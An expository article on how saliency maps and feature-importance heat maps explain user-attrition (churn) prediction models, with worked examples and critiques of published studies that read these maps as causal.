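# Saliency maps and feature-importance heat maps as explanations of user-behaviour models

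## Predicting which users leave, and what a heat map shows

Attrition is the loss of users from a service or a course within a stated period. Companies usually call it churn, and course providers call it dropout. Keeping a customer tends to cost less than finding a new one, so many firms train models on records of user behaviour to estimate who will leave next. A probability alone gives a retention team little to act on, so analysts often add a heat map, which colours each day and each recorded behaviour by some score of its importance to the prediction. People interpret these maps in at least five different ways, even though they look easy to read.

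### The log and its two windows

The model's input is an activity log, a table for one user with time steps along one side and recorded behaviours along the other. *LUMOS* (Nigam, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example from the Indian fantasy-sports company Dream11, with 13 measures of daily activity over 360 days. A day without activity is a row of zeros. Days before the user signed up are filled with a different value so that the model can distinguish a new user from an existing user who was inactive. *A Blended Deep Learning Approach for Predicting User Intended Actions* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2018) uses logs with the same layout for different behaviours. Its course logs cover videos, assignments and forum visits, and its logs from the music service KKBox count songs by how much of each the listener played.

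The model uses activity from a past period, the observation window, to predict whether a user will leave during a later period, the target window. Each user in the training data has a label, 1 if they left during the target window and 0 if they did not. Tan and colleagues use 30 days of course activity to predict attrition over the next 10 days, and 720 days of listening to predict it over the next 30.

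The target window need not start as soon as the log ends. In *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2018) ran a contest on logs from the online game Blade & Soul. They left three weeks between the end of the log and the start of a five-week target window, because a publisher needs about that long to prepare and run a campaign. Nothing a player did in those three weeks affected the label, so someone who played every day of the gap and then stopped was labelled a leaver. A player could also disappear for a month and come back without being labelled one.

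These choices can change the results a good deal. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Early Is Early Enough?*, varied them on the KKBox data and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With the group of subscribers and the decision date held fixed, AUC rose from 0.880 with 7 days of history to 0.901 with 120. When they instead predicted which of the remaining subscribers would leave between the current day and day 180, AUC fell from 0.899 at day 7 to 0.821 at day 45 and only partly recovered after that. It fell because the target window was shrinking and the easy cases had already gone, not because more history made the data worse. A heat map explains a model built with one such design, and a map from another design could look different for the same user.

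### How a user comes to count as gone

Where there is a contract, the label comes from a recorded event. A KKBox subscriber counts as lost if no valid renewal follows within 30 days of the subscription's expiry. The Open University data that Han and colleagues also use include the dates on which students withdrew. Contract labels still depend partly on how they are calculated. When Han and colleagues rebuilt the KKBox labels from payment records, their labels matched the official ones for 92.1% of the users in both sets. They attribute the difference to the date from which each version counts. A single label can also cover different kinds of departure. Ahlstrand, Borg and colleagues predict the termination of business phone subscriptions in *Using Transformers for B2B Contractual Churn Prediction Based on Customer Behavior Data*. Their label includes customers who chose a competitor, failed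 to pay or went out of business.

Most games, shops and free services have no such event to record. Lee and colleagues found that only 1% of players who had been inactive for over a year had deleted their accounts. The analyst therefore has to choose how long a period of inactivity counts as leaving. Game studies have used anything from ten days to five weeks. *Early Churn Prediction from Large Scale User-Product Interaction Time Series* (2023) uses one week for a fantasy-sports platform, and *ChurnNet* (2026) lists 3, 6 and 12 months without a purchase as common rules in retail. The analyst must also decide which actions count as activity. *Transfer Learning using Representation Learning in Massive Open Online Courses* (2018) counts only video events, because labels based on every kind of click were noisy, so a student who stops watching videos but still reads the forum is labelled as having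 dropped out.

Bugajev, Kriauzienė and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Churn Labelling Rules on Churn Prediction in Telecommunications*, examined the longest period of inactivity for each customer of a phone company over 275 days. They estimated that a rule that counts customers as lost after 30 days of inactivity correctly labels up to 59.4% of those who leave for good, and a 90-day rule up to 92.2%. They consider both figures pessimistic because, at any given moment, only some of the customers who ever take long pauses are in the middle of one. However, Bugajev, Kriauzienė and Chadyšas (2025), in *Realistic Data Delays and Alternative Inactivity Definitions in Telecom Churn*, point out that a company that waits 90 days to confirm a loss can do little about it afterwards. They trained a model on 40-day labels and found that it still caught about nine in ten of the customers lost under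 the 90-day rule, but with more false alarms.

The label matters for heat maps because it is what the model learns to predict. *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (Mufti, Hammad and colleagues, 2026) studies an on-demand car-wash service. It summarises 30 days of a customer's bookings and sets the label to 1 if no qualifying activity follows in the next 30 days. More than half of the customers made two bookings or fewer in four months. Someone who books a wash every six weeks would therefore get the label 1 after every wash. A heat map of this model explains a prediction of 30 days without qualifying activity, which is related to leaving but not the same.

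### From a log to a score

A sequence model turns a time-ordered activity log into a single score. One common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes the log one row at a time and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. At each row it computes how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new row to add, and how much of the result to pass on. A last layer converts the final state into a score. A transformer processes all the days together. It turns each day into a list of numbers, adds a marker for the day's position, and then computes new lists as weighted averages across the days, using attention weights that are positive and add up to one. Nigam and colleagues compute 360 such weights, one for each past day, for every future day they predict. Ahlstrand and colleagues feed a transformer 120 days of telecom data, average its outputs, and pass the average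 to a final layer that gives a probability.

The score before its conversion into a probability is the logit, written z. The probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that z = 0 corresponds to 0.5. A model with only two inputs is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong with a heat map:

z = 1 − 0.5a + 2v

Here a is the number of days the user was active last week, and v is the number of visits to the cancellation page. The model is invented for illustration. A typical user with four active days and no visits (a = 4, v = 0) has z = −1 and p = 0.27. User A, with no active days and one visit (a = 0, v = 1), has z = 3 and p = 0.95.

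Many heat maps are computed from gradients. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the logit of the small model, the slopes are the coefficients, −0.5 for a and 2 for v. In an LSTM or a transformer, the slopes generally differ from one user to the next, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them for one user.

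### What the picture looks like

To make a heat map, an analyst replaces every entry of the log with an importance score and colours the cell accordingly. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) reviews methods that score the inputs to sequence models using gradients, attention weights, or the internal activity of a convolutional network (one that slides small filters along the sequence). All of these methods can produce much the same grid. The term "saliency map" is best reserved for a heat map whose scores are gradients of the model's output with respect to its inputs. Another kind of score is an attribution, which assigns part of one prediction to one input.

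The small map below, also invented, uses numbers instead of colours. Each entry is an attribution, and a positive value means that the cell raised the logit.

| | 4 weeks ago | 3 weeks ago | 2 weeks ago | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user: active days | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One user: cancellation-page visits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of 1,000 users: active days | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
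| Average of 1,000 users: cancellation-page visits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The brightest cell for this user is last week's visit to the cancellation page. In the overall map, which averages over many users, that cell is dimmer than the one for active days. If 50 of 1,000 users visited the page and each visit scored 2.0, the average is 0.1, even though nothing else in those 50 users' logs scored nearly as high. An overall map can therefore hide a strong but rare signal. It can also hide opposing signals, because scores of +0.8 for one user and −0.8 for another average to zero. Taking absolute values first prevents this but discards the direction. Some overall maps also drop the behaviours. In their study of Adobe and other subscribers, Tan and colleagues sum the scores of all behaviours at each time step, which leaves a strip that shows only when activity mattered.

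A heat map of a user's activity log has no cells for inputs outside the log, such as a subscriber's age or payment plan. These often enter the model separately, and on some services they account for most of its accuracy. For KKBox, Han and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.878 from profile and contract data without any listening data, whereas behaviour without the contract data gave only 0.67 to 0.70. In the Open University data, by contrast, demographic facts gave 0.556, barely better than guessing, and adding 120 days of course activity raised the figure to 0.743. A heat map of a listening log may therefore show only the less important part of what a model uses.

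People tend to start interpreting a heat map as soon as they label its bright cells. Nigam and colleagues publish a heat map of attention over the 360 days before the start of a cricket season. The last week or two stand out, and the researchers match other peaks to past tournaments, including the previous season's final at day 42 and the start of the last season at day 298. Since the days run from oldest to newest, that season would have ended eight months before it began, so at least one of the labels must be wrong. The peaks may be real, but the map contains only weights, and people who knew the fixture list supplied the explanation.

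### Five readings of a bright cell

If the cell for last week's visits to the cancellation page is bright, a reader might take that to mean any of the following.

1. Sensitivity: a small change in the number of visits would change the model's score for this user.
2. Contribution: the visits that this user actually made raised or lowered the score, compared with some reference user.
3. Reliance: the model makes real use of this input, so that its predictions would change if the information were missing or scrambled.
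4. Association: users who visit the page leave more often, or less often, than users who do not.
5. Cause: changing whether users visit the page would change how many of them leave.

Sensitivity and contribution already differ in the small model. The slope for v is 2 for both the typical user and User A, so the logit is equally sensitive to visits for both. But the typical user has made no visits, so v contributes nothing to that prediction when the reference user has made none either. User A's single visit raises z from 1 to 3, and the probability from 0.73 to 0.95. The equation contains v, but how much the model relies on v across a whole user base depends on how many people ever open the page.

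The equation does not show whether visiting the cancellation page is associated with leaving or causes it. Learning whether visitors leave more often requires counting how many real users leave. Even a strong association could arise because people decide to leave first and then look for the page. The visit would then be a symptom of the decision rather than its cause, and hiding the page might annoy these users without keeping them.

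Published work does not always keep these readings apart. Mufti and colleagues scored the inputs of a decision-tree model for the car-wash service and presented the top ones, such as the trend in bookings and the days since the last booking, as "churn drivers". The scores describe what the trees used to predict silence, but nobody tested the effect of changing a customer's bookings. Ahlstrand and colleagues more carefully distinguish models of risk, which identify the customers likely to leave, from models of uplift, which estimate how much an action changes a customer's probability of leaving. They modelled only risk because they had no record of how past retention campaigns had turned out.

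## How studies of attrition have made and read heat maps

When Tan and colleagues published their study in 2018, most research on attrition aimed to predict it more accurately, and little tried to explain the predictions. The group, from the New Jersey Institute of Technology and Adobe, built a new sequence model and made saliency maps of it for students, music listeners and Adobe subscribers. They drew fairly bold conclusions from the maps, some of which the study's own data do not support.

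### A model that predicts at every snapshot

The study covers online courses, KKBox and Adobe's design software subscription, Creative Cloud. In each case the researchers divided the log into snapshots, which are periods as long as the target window.

| | Online courses | KKBox | Adobe Creative Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 120,542 enrolments | 112,118 for building the model, 156,029 for testing it | confidential |
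| Share who left | 79% | 17% and 14% | confidential |
| Length of the log | 30 days | 720 days | 360 days |
| Length of a snapshot | 10 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Snapshots per log | 3 | 24 | 12 |

The model has three input paths. The activity path takes the daily log. Its convolutional layer, with 14 filters, condenses the days of each snapshot into a few numbers, and two LSTM layers then process the snapshots in order. The dynamic path takes facts that can change from one snapshot to the next, such as whether a subscription renews automatically. The static path takes fixed facts, such as the user's city. A final set of layers combines the outputs of the three paths.

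During training the model makes a prediction at the end of every snapshot. For KKBox that means 24 predictions per subscriber, each about the 30 days that follow. The training loss adds up the errors of all of them:

loss = L_C + k·L_(C−1) + k²·L_(C−2) + …

Here C is the number of snapshots, L_t is the average error of the predictions made at the end of snapshot t, and k is a number no greater than 1. With k = 0.5, an error in the last snapshot counts fully, an error in the one before counts half, and the weight keeps halving for earlier snapshots. The researchers chose k by trying several values on validation data. At each step the LSTM also receives the user's actual status from the previous snapshot. After training, the researchers use only the last prediction.

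On KKBox the model reached an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.939 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.929 for an ordinary LSTM. Their F1 scores were 0.762, 0.731 and 0.717, respectively. F1 combines the share of flagged users who really leave with the share of leavers the model flags. When the researchers trained versions with one path missing, performance on KKBox suffered most without the activity path, less without the dynamic path and least without the static path.

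### Two ways of averaging the slopes

For every test user, Tan and colleagues computed the slope of the predicted probability with respect to each input. They then averaged these slopes in two ways.

For profile features, they kept the signs and took the mean over all test users. A positive score therefore means that raising the feature slightly would raise the predicted probability on average, but not necessarily for most users, since a few steep positive slopes can outweigh many shallow negative ones.

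For activity, the researchers took absolute values, averaged them over users and summed them across all behaviours for each day. The KKBox strip combines seven listening measures, from the number of songs a listener abandoned in the first quarter of the song to the total seconds played. Because the signs are gone, the strip doesn't show whether activity raises or lowers the prediction. It also can't show whether abandoned songs matter in a different way from finished ones. The researchers describe no map for the user's previous status, although the full model also receives it.

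### Peaks around payments, or around snapshot boundaries

In both the course data and the KKBox data, the activity scores rise and fall in a regular cycle, with peaks near the boundaries between snapshots. The peaks tend to get higher towards the target window. Tan and colleagues concluded that what users do around the time of a payment is especially informative.

The course data make this explanation hard to accept. The course logs and student profiles contain no payment data, yet the same kind of peak appears, this time near boundaries 10 days apart. Deadlines don't obviously explain the peaks either, because coursework usually runs on a weekly timetable.

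For KKBox the payment explanation is more plausible, but the map does not rule out the alternative. Many KKBox plans last 30 days, as do the snapshots, so payments and snapshot boundaries recur at the same interval. Subscribers' plans also expire on different dates, whereas the snapshots start on the same calendar date for everyone. Averaging over many thousands of users should therefore blur any peak tied to individual payment dates, unless a large share of users pay close to a boundary.

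The design of the model could produce the peaks without any payments. This is an inference from the published architecture, and the researchers did not test it. The convolutional filters use the same weights in every snapshot. Write x(t, m, n) for behaviour n on day m of snapshot t. If each filter spans exactly one snapshot, as the step from daily inputs to one output per snapshot suggests, then filter s computes

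f_s(t) = Σ_m Σ_n W_s(m, n) · x(t, m, n)

and the slope of the final prediction R with respect to one cell of the log is

∂R/∂x(t, m, n) = Σ_s [∂R/∂f_s(t)] · W_s(m, n).

The term in square brackets depends on the snapshot, but the weights W_s depend only on the behaviour and the day's position within the snapshot. With a single filter, the map would therefore show the same pattern in every snapshot, and only the pattern's height would change.

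Suppose snapshots last three days, the filter has weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for a single behaviour, and the bracketed slopes for three successive snapshots are 0.5, 1 and 2. The slopes of the nine cells are then 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35 in the first snapshot, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 in the second, and 0.20, 0.40 and 1.40 in the third. The slope peaks at the end of every snapshot, and each peak is higher than the one before. With 14 filters the pattern can vary between snapshots, but it is always a mixture of the same 14 sets of weights.

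The training loss would help to put the peaks at the boundaries. Every prediction is about the period right after a boundary, and the days just before the boundary are likely to be the most informative about that period, so training would tend to give those days the largest weights.

Data on Adobe's subscribers provide a little more evidence. Tan and colleagues modelled them with an earlier version of the model, which lacked the factor k and the user's previous status. The activity map was again periodic, so neither component is necessary for the cycle. Most Adobe subscriptions were annual, and a yearly cycle could not repeat within a 360-day log. But some annual subscribers pay in monthly instalments, so payments and the 30-day snapshots both remain possible causes.

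Retraining the KKBox model on the same logs with snapshots of 20 or 45 days, and recomputing the label for each snapshot, could settle whether the peaks come from the design or from something subscribers do. The peaks would move to the new boundaries in the first case and stay 30 days apart in the second. Training a plain LSTM on the daily rows with a single prediction at the end would also help, because it has neither shared filters nor intermediate losses. Lining up the logs by each subscriber's own payment date would test the payment explanation more directly, since the peaks should become sharper if that explanation is right.

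### Cancellation and automatic renewal

Among the profile features for KKBox, Tan and colleagues name `is_cancel` and `is_auto_renew` as the most important dynamic ones. These were the only two features in the dynamic path, so the result is less informative than it seems. The most important static feature was the registration method, which the researchers did not interpret because the dataset gives only anonymous codes for it.

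The average slope for `is_cancel` was positive, and the researchers took this as proof that cancelling is positively correlated with attrition. Strictly, a slope describes the model, not the subscribers. The correlation is surely real, but the definition of attrition almost guarantees it, because the KKBox label counts anyone who cancels and does not renew within the 30 days allowed as having left.

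However, cancelling a subscription is not quite the same as having none. Gregory (2018), in *Predicting Customer Churn*, describes the model that beat 574 other teams in a prediction contest on the same data, and notes that KKBox customers commonly cancel one plan and later subscribe to another. Tan and colleagues also allow that a cancellation can be a change of plan. Even so, a retention team learns very little when the brightest profile feature on a map is whether the customer has a subscription, because people who cancelled tend not to have one.

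The negative slope for automatic renewal agrees with a strong association among real users. Han and colleagues counted outcomes among KKBox subscribers who had stayed for at least 180 days. Of those who had automatic renewal when they joined, 1.55% left at the next decision, compared with 25.9% of those who renewed by hand. The manual group made up 28% of these subscribers but 86.6% of those who left.

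Tan and colleagues interpreted automatic renewal as a sign that users intend to stay, which may be true of some. But a subscription renews until somebody cancels it, so people who have forgotten about the service count as retained along with people who love it. The label therefore cannot distinguish users who intend to stay from users who just haven't cancelled, and neither can a heat map of a model trained on that label.

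Which feature ranks as most important also depends on which features were available. Gregory tested 208 features and kept 76. In his final model, the length of the payment plan ranked first, with 6.6% of the total importance. Seven of the other nine features in his top ten came from the listening logs, and the highest-ranked cancellation feature, a rate of cancellations, had 3.8%. He remarked on how evenly the importance was spread. His percentages cannot be compared with average slopes, because they are different quantities from different kinds of model. But Tan and colleagues' list for KKBox included neither the price nor the length of the plan, so Gregory's top feature could not have appeared in their ranking.

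The same gap may help explain an apparent conflict between the two KKBox studies. Removing the activity path worsened the performance of Tan and colleagues' model most, whereas Han and colleagues found that contract data predicted attrition far better than listening did. Han and colleagues' contract data included plan and price. They also used data from only the first months after a subscriber joined, while Tan and colleagues used listening right up to the target window.

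### Risky months and improvement targets

Tan and colleagues also scored each month of subscription age for Adobe. They describe the four riskiest months, the 15th, 25th, 2nd and 34th, as all lying around the renewal dates of the annual plan. The 25th month fits that description well, but the 34th comes two months before a renewal, the 15th comes about three months after one, and the 2nd is far from any.

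A match this loose would often arise by chance. The study covers subscriptions of up to three years, with renewals after 12, 24 and 36 months. Half of the 36 months (9 to 15, 21 to 27 and 33 to 36) lie within three months of a renewal, so four months picked at random would on average include two that fit, and the study's four include three. Subscribers may well be more likely to leave Adobe around renewal, but these scores are weak evidence for it, and counting departures by month would have answered the question without a model.

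According to the paper's abstract, the method "suggests actionable improvement targets for business practice". The study did not test this, since the researchers did not change anything for any group of users and then measure attrition. The maps also don't point to an obvious change, because the activity strip has no direction and the leading profile feature is cancellation.

Tan and colleagues also did not validate the maps. They did not blank out the highlighted days to see whether the predictions changed, compute the scores by a second method, or retrain the model to see whether the same peaks returned. Their experiments with missing paths come closest, but they show only that the activity log as a whole is useful, not which days matter. The model's accuracy does not validate the maps either. On KKBox, a random forest with no snapshots or shared filters came within about 0.02 of the model's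 AUC, so a model can predict these users well without a cycle at the snapshot boundaries.

### Maintenance visits and expert explanations

A year later, Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Reasoning of Feature Attribution with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a heat-map tool for business customers who receive maintenance visits. The data contain about 31,000 monthly events from 2,584 customers, with 14 features describing product usage and contact with engineers. An LSTM with attention predicted with an accuracy of 0.78 which customers would leave.

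The scores in these maps are attention weights, one weight α_t for each month t. The model bases its prediction on the weighted sum c = Σ α_t h_t, where h_t is the LSTM's memory after month t. The researchers traced each weight back to the feature values recorded in that month. Each cell in their grid represents a pair of values, such as one scheduled visit and two contacts in total. Its colour shows whether the pair carries more weight among customers who stayed (blue) or left (red).

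This procedure gives each month only one weight, so every value recorded in that month shares it, whether or not the model used that value. Because h_t carries information from every month up to t, a large weight on August may reflect something that happened in May. The colours also depend on how many customers of each kind have a given pair of values, so a red cell partly reflects which customers left and only partly reflects the model. Wang and colleagues observe that the grids tend to be most intense where activity counts are low, because low counts are the most common.

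The maintenance results surprised the researchers. In the map, one unscheduled visit a month was associated with staying, and contact that consisted only of scheduled visits was associated with leaving, even though an unscheduled visit usually means that something has broken. According to experts at the company, if an engineer fails to solve a problem at the first visit, the next visit is a scheduled one. A single unscheduled visit would then mean that the engineer had solved the problem at once. The researchers concluded that the observation "verifies" the importance of quick problem solving.

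The map does not verify this hypothesis. Customers who use a product heavily will have more breakdowns and may also have the most reason to keep it, while those who have stopped using it have nothing to report. This would produce the same blue cell that the hypothesis predicts. The researchers could have compared customers with similar usage whose problems took one visit to fix with those whose problems took several, but they report no such comparison.

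The graphs of contact over time show how much freedom this kind of interpretation allows. In one, frequent early contact that later declines is typical of customers who left. In another, which combines contact with unscheduled maintenance, more contact in the first half of the year and less in the second is a sign of staying. People who know the business could probably have explained either result or its opposite, though perhaps both patterns are real and the combination with maintenance makes the difference.

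Wang and colleagues attempted one practical check. Guided by the maps, data engineers collected more detailed records on contact with customers, and accuracy rose by 0.05. A tenth of the customers were held out for testing, so the gain amounts to about 13 more correct predictions. The researchers took this as proof that their approach reveals which features matter. A fair test would also have added detail to features that the map ranked low, since extra data may improve a model whichever features it describes. They also reported that the usage features had ranked above the contact features they chose to refine.

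### Step counts in a health app

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelog Data-Based Prediction Model of Digital Health Care App Customer Churn*, went back to the raw data and looked at the feature that their scores ranked first. The two earlier groups had not done this.

One study examined Korean users of Noom, an app in which human coaches advise people on diet and exercise. All had paid for a 16-week programme. The study included 934 leavers, who obtained a refund after the seven-day trial but before the programme ended, and 934 retained users, who completed the full 112 days. An LSTM processed daily records of meals, weight and steps, and the topics of the messages users sent to their coaches. It reached an F1 score of 0.89.

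To explain the model, Kwon and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the user's data. Steps per day had the highest average score across users and days (0.1085), followed by calories from afternoon snacks (0.0999) and the ratio of received to sent messages (0.0967). The highest-scoring message topic was bad habits such as drinking and late-night eating (0.0875). The scores grew towards the end of the log.

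In the raw data, leavers walked about as much at the end (4,532 steps a day) as at the start (4,774), while the average among retained users fell by half, from 5,048 to 2,485. A coach who saw only the ranking might guess the opposite, that people who stop walking are about to give up.

This does not mean that walking less keeps people in the programme. A retained user's last day is day 112, whereas leavers stayed for 44 days on average, and retained users may have walked just as much as leavers on day 44. Missing records may also explain part of the fall. Retained users had step data on 74% of their days and leavers on 92%. If the average counts days without data as zero steps, it will decline as people stop carrying the phone or using the app.

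Low step counts may therefore have helped the model to recognise that a user was far into the programme, which only retained users could be. Every retained log lasted exactly 112 days and every leaver's log was shorter, so anything that reveals a log's length also reveals whether the user left. Kwon and colleagues saw this danger, so they filled the shorter logs with zeros and added a masking layer that makes the LSTM skip the filled days. But an LSTM updates its memory once for every day it does not skip, and the final memory can still carry some trace of the number of updates. The model evidently did not exploit this fully, or its F1 score would have been close to 1, but how far it did so is unknown. The researchers could find out by cutting the retained users' logs to the same lengths as the leavers' and retraining the model.

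The scores' emphasis on late days has better support. Without the last week of data, the F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.77, so the model needs information from those days to perform at its best. The evidence for practical benefits is thinner. Kwon and colleagues write that talking about bad habits can affect attrition and that companies could act on this knowledge, but they acknowledge that their study looks only at past records and that someone still has to test whether helping at-risk users early makes a difference.

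### Recent frameworks

Newer studies mention explanation more often, but some show none. In *RadarSeq*, Najafi, Sepanj and Jafari (2025) predicted which of about 16,000 delivery couriers would become inactive for 45 days. They drew each day's behaviour as a small radar chart, a polygon whose corners represent features such as earnings and trips, and passed 50 of these images to a convolutional network and an LSTM. The AUC was 0.981. They state that they analysed the model with SHAP and Grad-CAM, and that such tools build managers' confidence. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each adds in combination with different subsets of the others. Grad-CAM uses gradients to highlight regions of an image. However, the paper presents no map and no finding from either method.

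Two frameworks from June 2026 do present results, but they explain decision trees that work on summaries of the log. In their study of car-wash bookings, Mufti and colleagues trained both an LSTM and a set of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The LSTM caught 96.1% of the customers who went silent, and the researchers credit it with capturing how disengagement develops over time, but they explain only the trees.

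The researchers ranked 40 features by gain, the improvement in fit that the trees achieve by splitting on a feature, and then by SHAP. The trend in bookings ranked first by gain, followed by the success rate at weekends. Because the two methods largely agreed, the researchers concluded that the "churn drivers" were robust. The agreement does not show that, because both methods describe the same fitted trees and can agree perfectly about a pattern that another training run or another model would not reproduce.

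The list gives some reason for caution because its leading features include the months of a customer's first and last bookings. The training data came from the last months of 2024, so these features mostly record where in a short stretch of the calendar a booking fell. They may improve predictions within that stretch, but it is hard to see how they drive anyone away. When Mufti and colleagues tested their models on customers from the summer of 2025, the AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.911 for the trees and from 0.940 to 0.830 for the LSTM. This was a good test of the predictions, but the researchers did not report whether the ranking of drivers was the same in the new data.

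*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (Mismar, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) presents the other framework, which covers tens of millions of prepaid customers of a mobile operator. A customer counts as lost after 180 days without a top-up, and the model predicts this three months ahead. Some of its roughly 800 features come hourly and others monthly. To make them comparable, the researchers replaced each series with its minimum, maximum and three quartiles.

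That step discards the order of events. A customer whose spending collapsed in December can have the same five numbers as one whose spending recovered from a collapse in July. No heat map of this model could show when something mattered, and Mismar and colleagues do not offer one. Their SHAP scores rank whole features, with length of time as a customer, recent revenue and an index of service quality near the top. Measurements from the radio network make up 65% of all features, but none is in the top ten.

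Mismar and colleagues checked the low rank of the network measurements by training a model on network data alone. It performed badly, with its best F1 score at a threshold where it labelled every customer a leaver, though only 45% of them were. This supports the low rank, at least for the measurements the study used, which were averages for the cell site where each customer connected most often. Network quality may still matter to customers, because the service-quality index, which ranked second, comes from network measurements of individual customers. The researchers ran no matching test for the top-ranked features, such as training a model without the length of time as a customer.

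Mismar and colleagues' framework also turns the scores into plain English automatically. In one of the resulting sentences, subscribers with lower tenure "tend to have higher churn risk". A manager will probably take this as a fact about customers, although it comes from the model's scores. The researchers explain that the sentences concern predicted risk, call the features "predictive contributors", and state that a company needs uplift analysis to know whether better service or a special offer would keep anyone. They do not always keep to this wording, though, and at one point write that poor voice and video quality "can strongly influence churn".

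## Sensitivity: what the gradient at one user measures

Tan and colleagues' maps show slopes, and a slope is evidence only for sensitivity, one of the five readings of a bright cell. The method comes from image recognition, where every input is the brightness of a pixel. An activity log mixes days, visits and seconds, and many of its entries are zero, so some problems that hardly matter for photographs become serious.

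### From a curve to a list of slopes

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the saliency map for deep image classifiers. They began with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a smooth function looks almost straight over a short enough distance, and the first-order Taylor expansion gives the straight version. For a log x close to the log x₀ of an actual user, it is

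z(x) ≈ z(x₀) + Σ_i g_i · (x_i − x₀_i), with g_i = ∂z/∂x_i at x₀.

The slopes g_i take the place of the weights, but only for this user's log and logs very similar to it. The saliency map shows the absolute value of g_i in cell i. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three slopes. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010.

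They also checked the maps by using them to locate objects in photographs, although they had trained the network only on the names of the objects. With five guesses per image, the error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for that year's contest winner, whose training was not limited to names. The slopes therefore contained information about where the objects were. A log has no visible object in it, so an analyst cannot check a map of attrition this way.

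Each slope describes an infinitesimal change in one input while every other input stays fixed. User logs often can't change this way. Page visits, for example, are counted in whole numbers, so the smallest possible change is one visit. Many columns also can't change independently. KKBox records both the number of songs played and the total seconds of listening, so the slope for songs describes a log in which a subscriber plays more songs without adding any listening time, which is impossible.

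The straight-line approximation can also fail quickly. In the small invented model, z = 1 − 0.5a + 2v, where a is active days and v is visits to the cancellation page. The typical user, with four active days and no visits, has a probability of 0.27, and the slope of the probability with respect to visits is 0.39. For one visit, the line predicts a probability of 0.66, while the model gives 0.73. For three visits, the line predicts 1.45, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, while the model gives 0.99.

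### Units

The gradient for an input depends on the unit in which it is measured. Suppose that an extra hour of listening lowers the logit by 0.36. The slope is −0.36 if listening time is in hours and −0.0001 if it is in seconds, although the model makes the same predictions. Depending on the unit, listening time could be the brightest row of the map or almost black next to a column that counts songs. Photographs largely avoid this problem because all pixels share one scale.

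The gradient depends on a feature's scale but not on its zero point. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function, one on images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other on the same images shifted to values from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients were identical.

Analysts can make slopes comparable across columns by multiplying each slope by the standard deviation of its input, which can reverse a ranking. In the small model the slope is 2 for visits and −0.5 for active days, so visits look four times as important. If active days have a standard deviation of 2, and 5% of users visit the page once while the rest never do (a standard deviation of 0.22), the scaled values are 0.44 for visits and −1.0 for active days. Both rankings are valid. The unscaled slopes compare one visit with one day, while the scaled slopes compare typical differences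 between users and so depend on the user base as well as the model. If the inputs were standardised before training, the map already shows scaled slopes.

### Probability or logit

An analyst can take the slope of the logit or the slope of the probability. The two are related by

dp/da = p(1 − p) · dz/da = −0.5 · p(1 − p).

For a user with a = 2 and v = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the slope is −0.125. For a user with a = 0 and v = 3, the probability is 0.999 and the slope is −0.00046, about 275 times smaller. The slope of the logit is −0.5 for both.

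Using the slope of the probability instead of the logit doesn't change the pattern within one user's map, because p(1 − p) multiplies every cell by the same number. It does affect an average across users. In a group of 100 users, 10 like the first user and 90 like the second, the 10 account for 97% of the average slope of the probability. Such an average map mostly describes the users whose predictions are near 0.5. Tan and colleagues averaged slopes of the probability, so this probably applies to their maps too, unless the logit was much steeper for the users with confident predictions.

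The uneven weighting is useful for other purposes. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) discusses a method that ranks training examples by how much their gradients vary during training. In a linear model, the gradient of the logit is the same for every example, so it cannot be used to rank them. The researchers switched to the gradient of the probability, which differs between examples, and found that it helped them detect wrong labels.

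### Signs

Slopes of opposite sign cancel in an overall map, as opposing attributions do. Suppose that each message to customer support raises the logit by 0.4 for long-standing customers, who write when something breaks, and lowers it by 0.4 for new customers, who write while learning to use the product. If each group is half the user base, the average slope is 0 and the average absolute slope is 0.4.

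Taking absolute values hides the direction of the slopes and stops random fluctuations from cancelling. Slopes that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 still have an average absolute value of about 0.4.

| Slopes across users | Average with signs | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 for everyone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +0.4 for half, −0.4 for half | 0 | 0.4 |
| Random scatter around 0 (normal distribution) | 0 | 0.4 |

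An absolute map looks the same in all three cases. Readers can identify the first case by comparing both averages, and can tell the other two apart with a histogram of the slopes, which has two spikes in one case and a single hump in the other. Tan and colleagues published only one of the two averages for each kind of input, so readers cannot compare the two for their maps.

The question of whether to keep the slope's sign also comes up with images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found signed slopes informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but got clearer maps for ordinary photographs from absolute values. They suggest that the sign depends on context in photographs, where brightening a ball strengthens the evidence for a ball if the background is dark and weakens it if the background is bright. The direction of the effect of support messages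 in the example above also depends on context.

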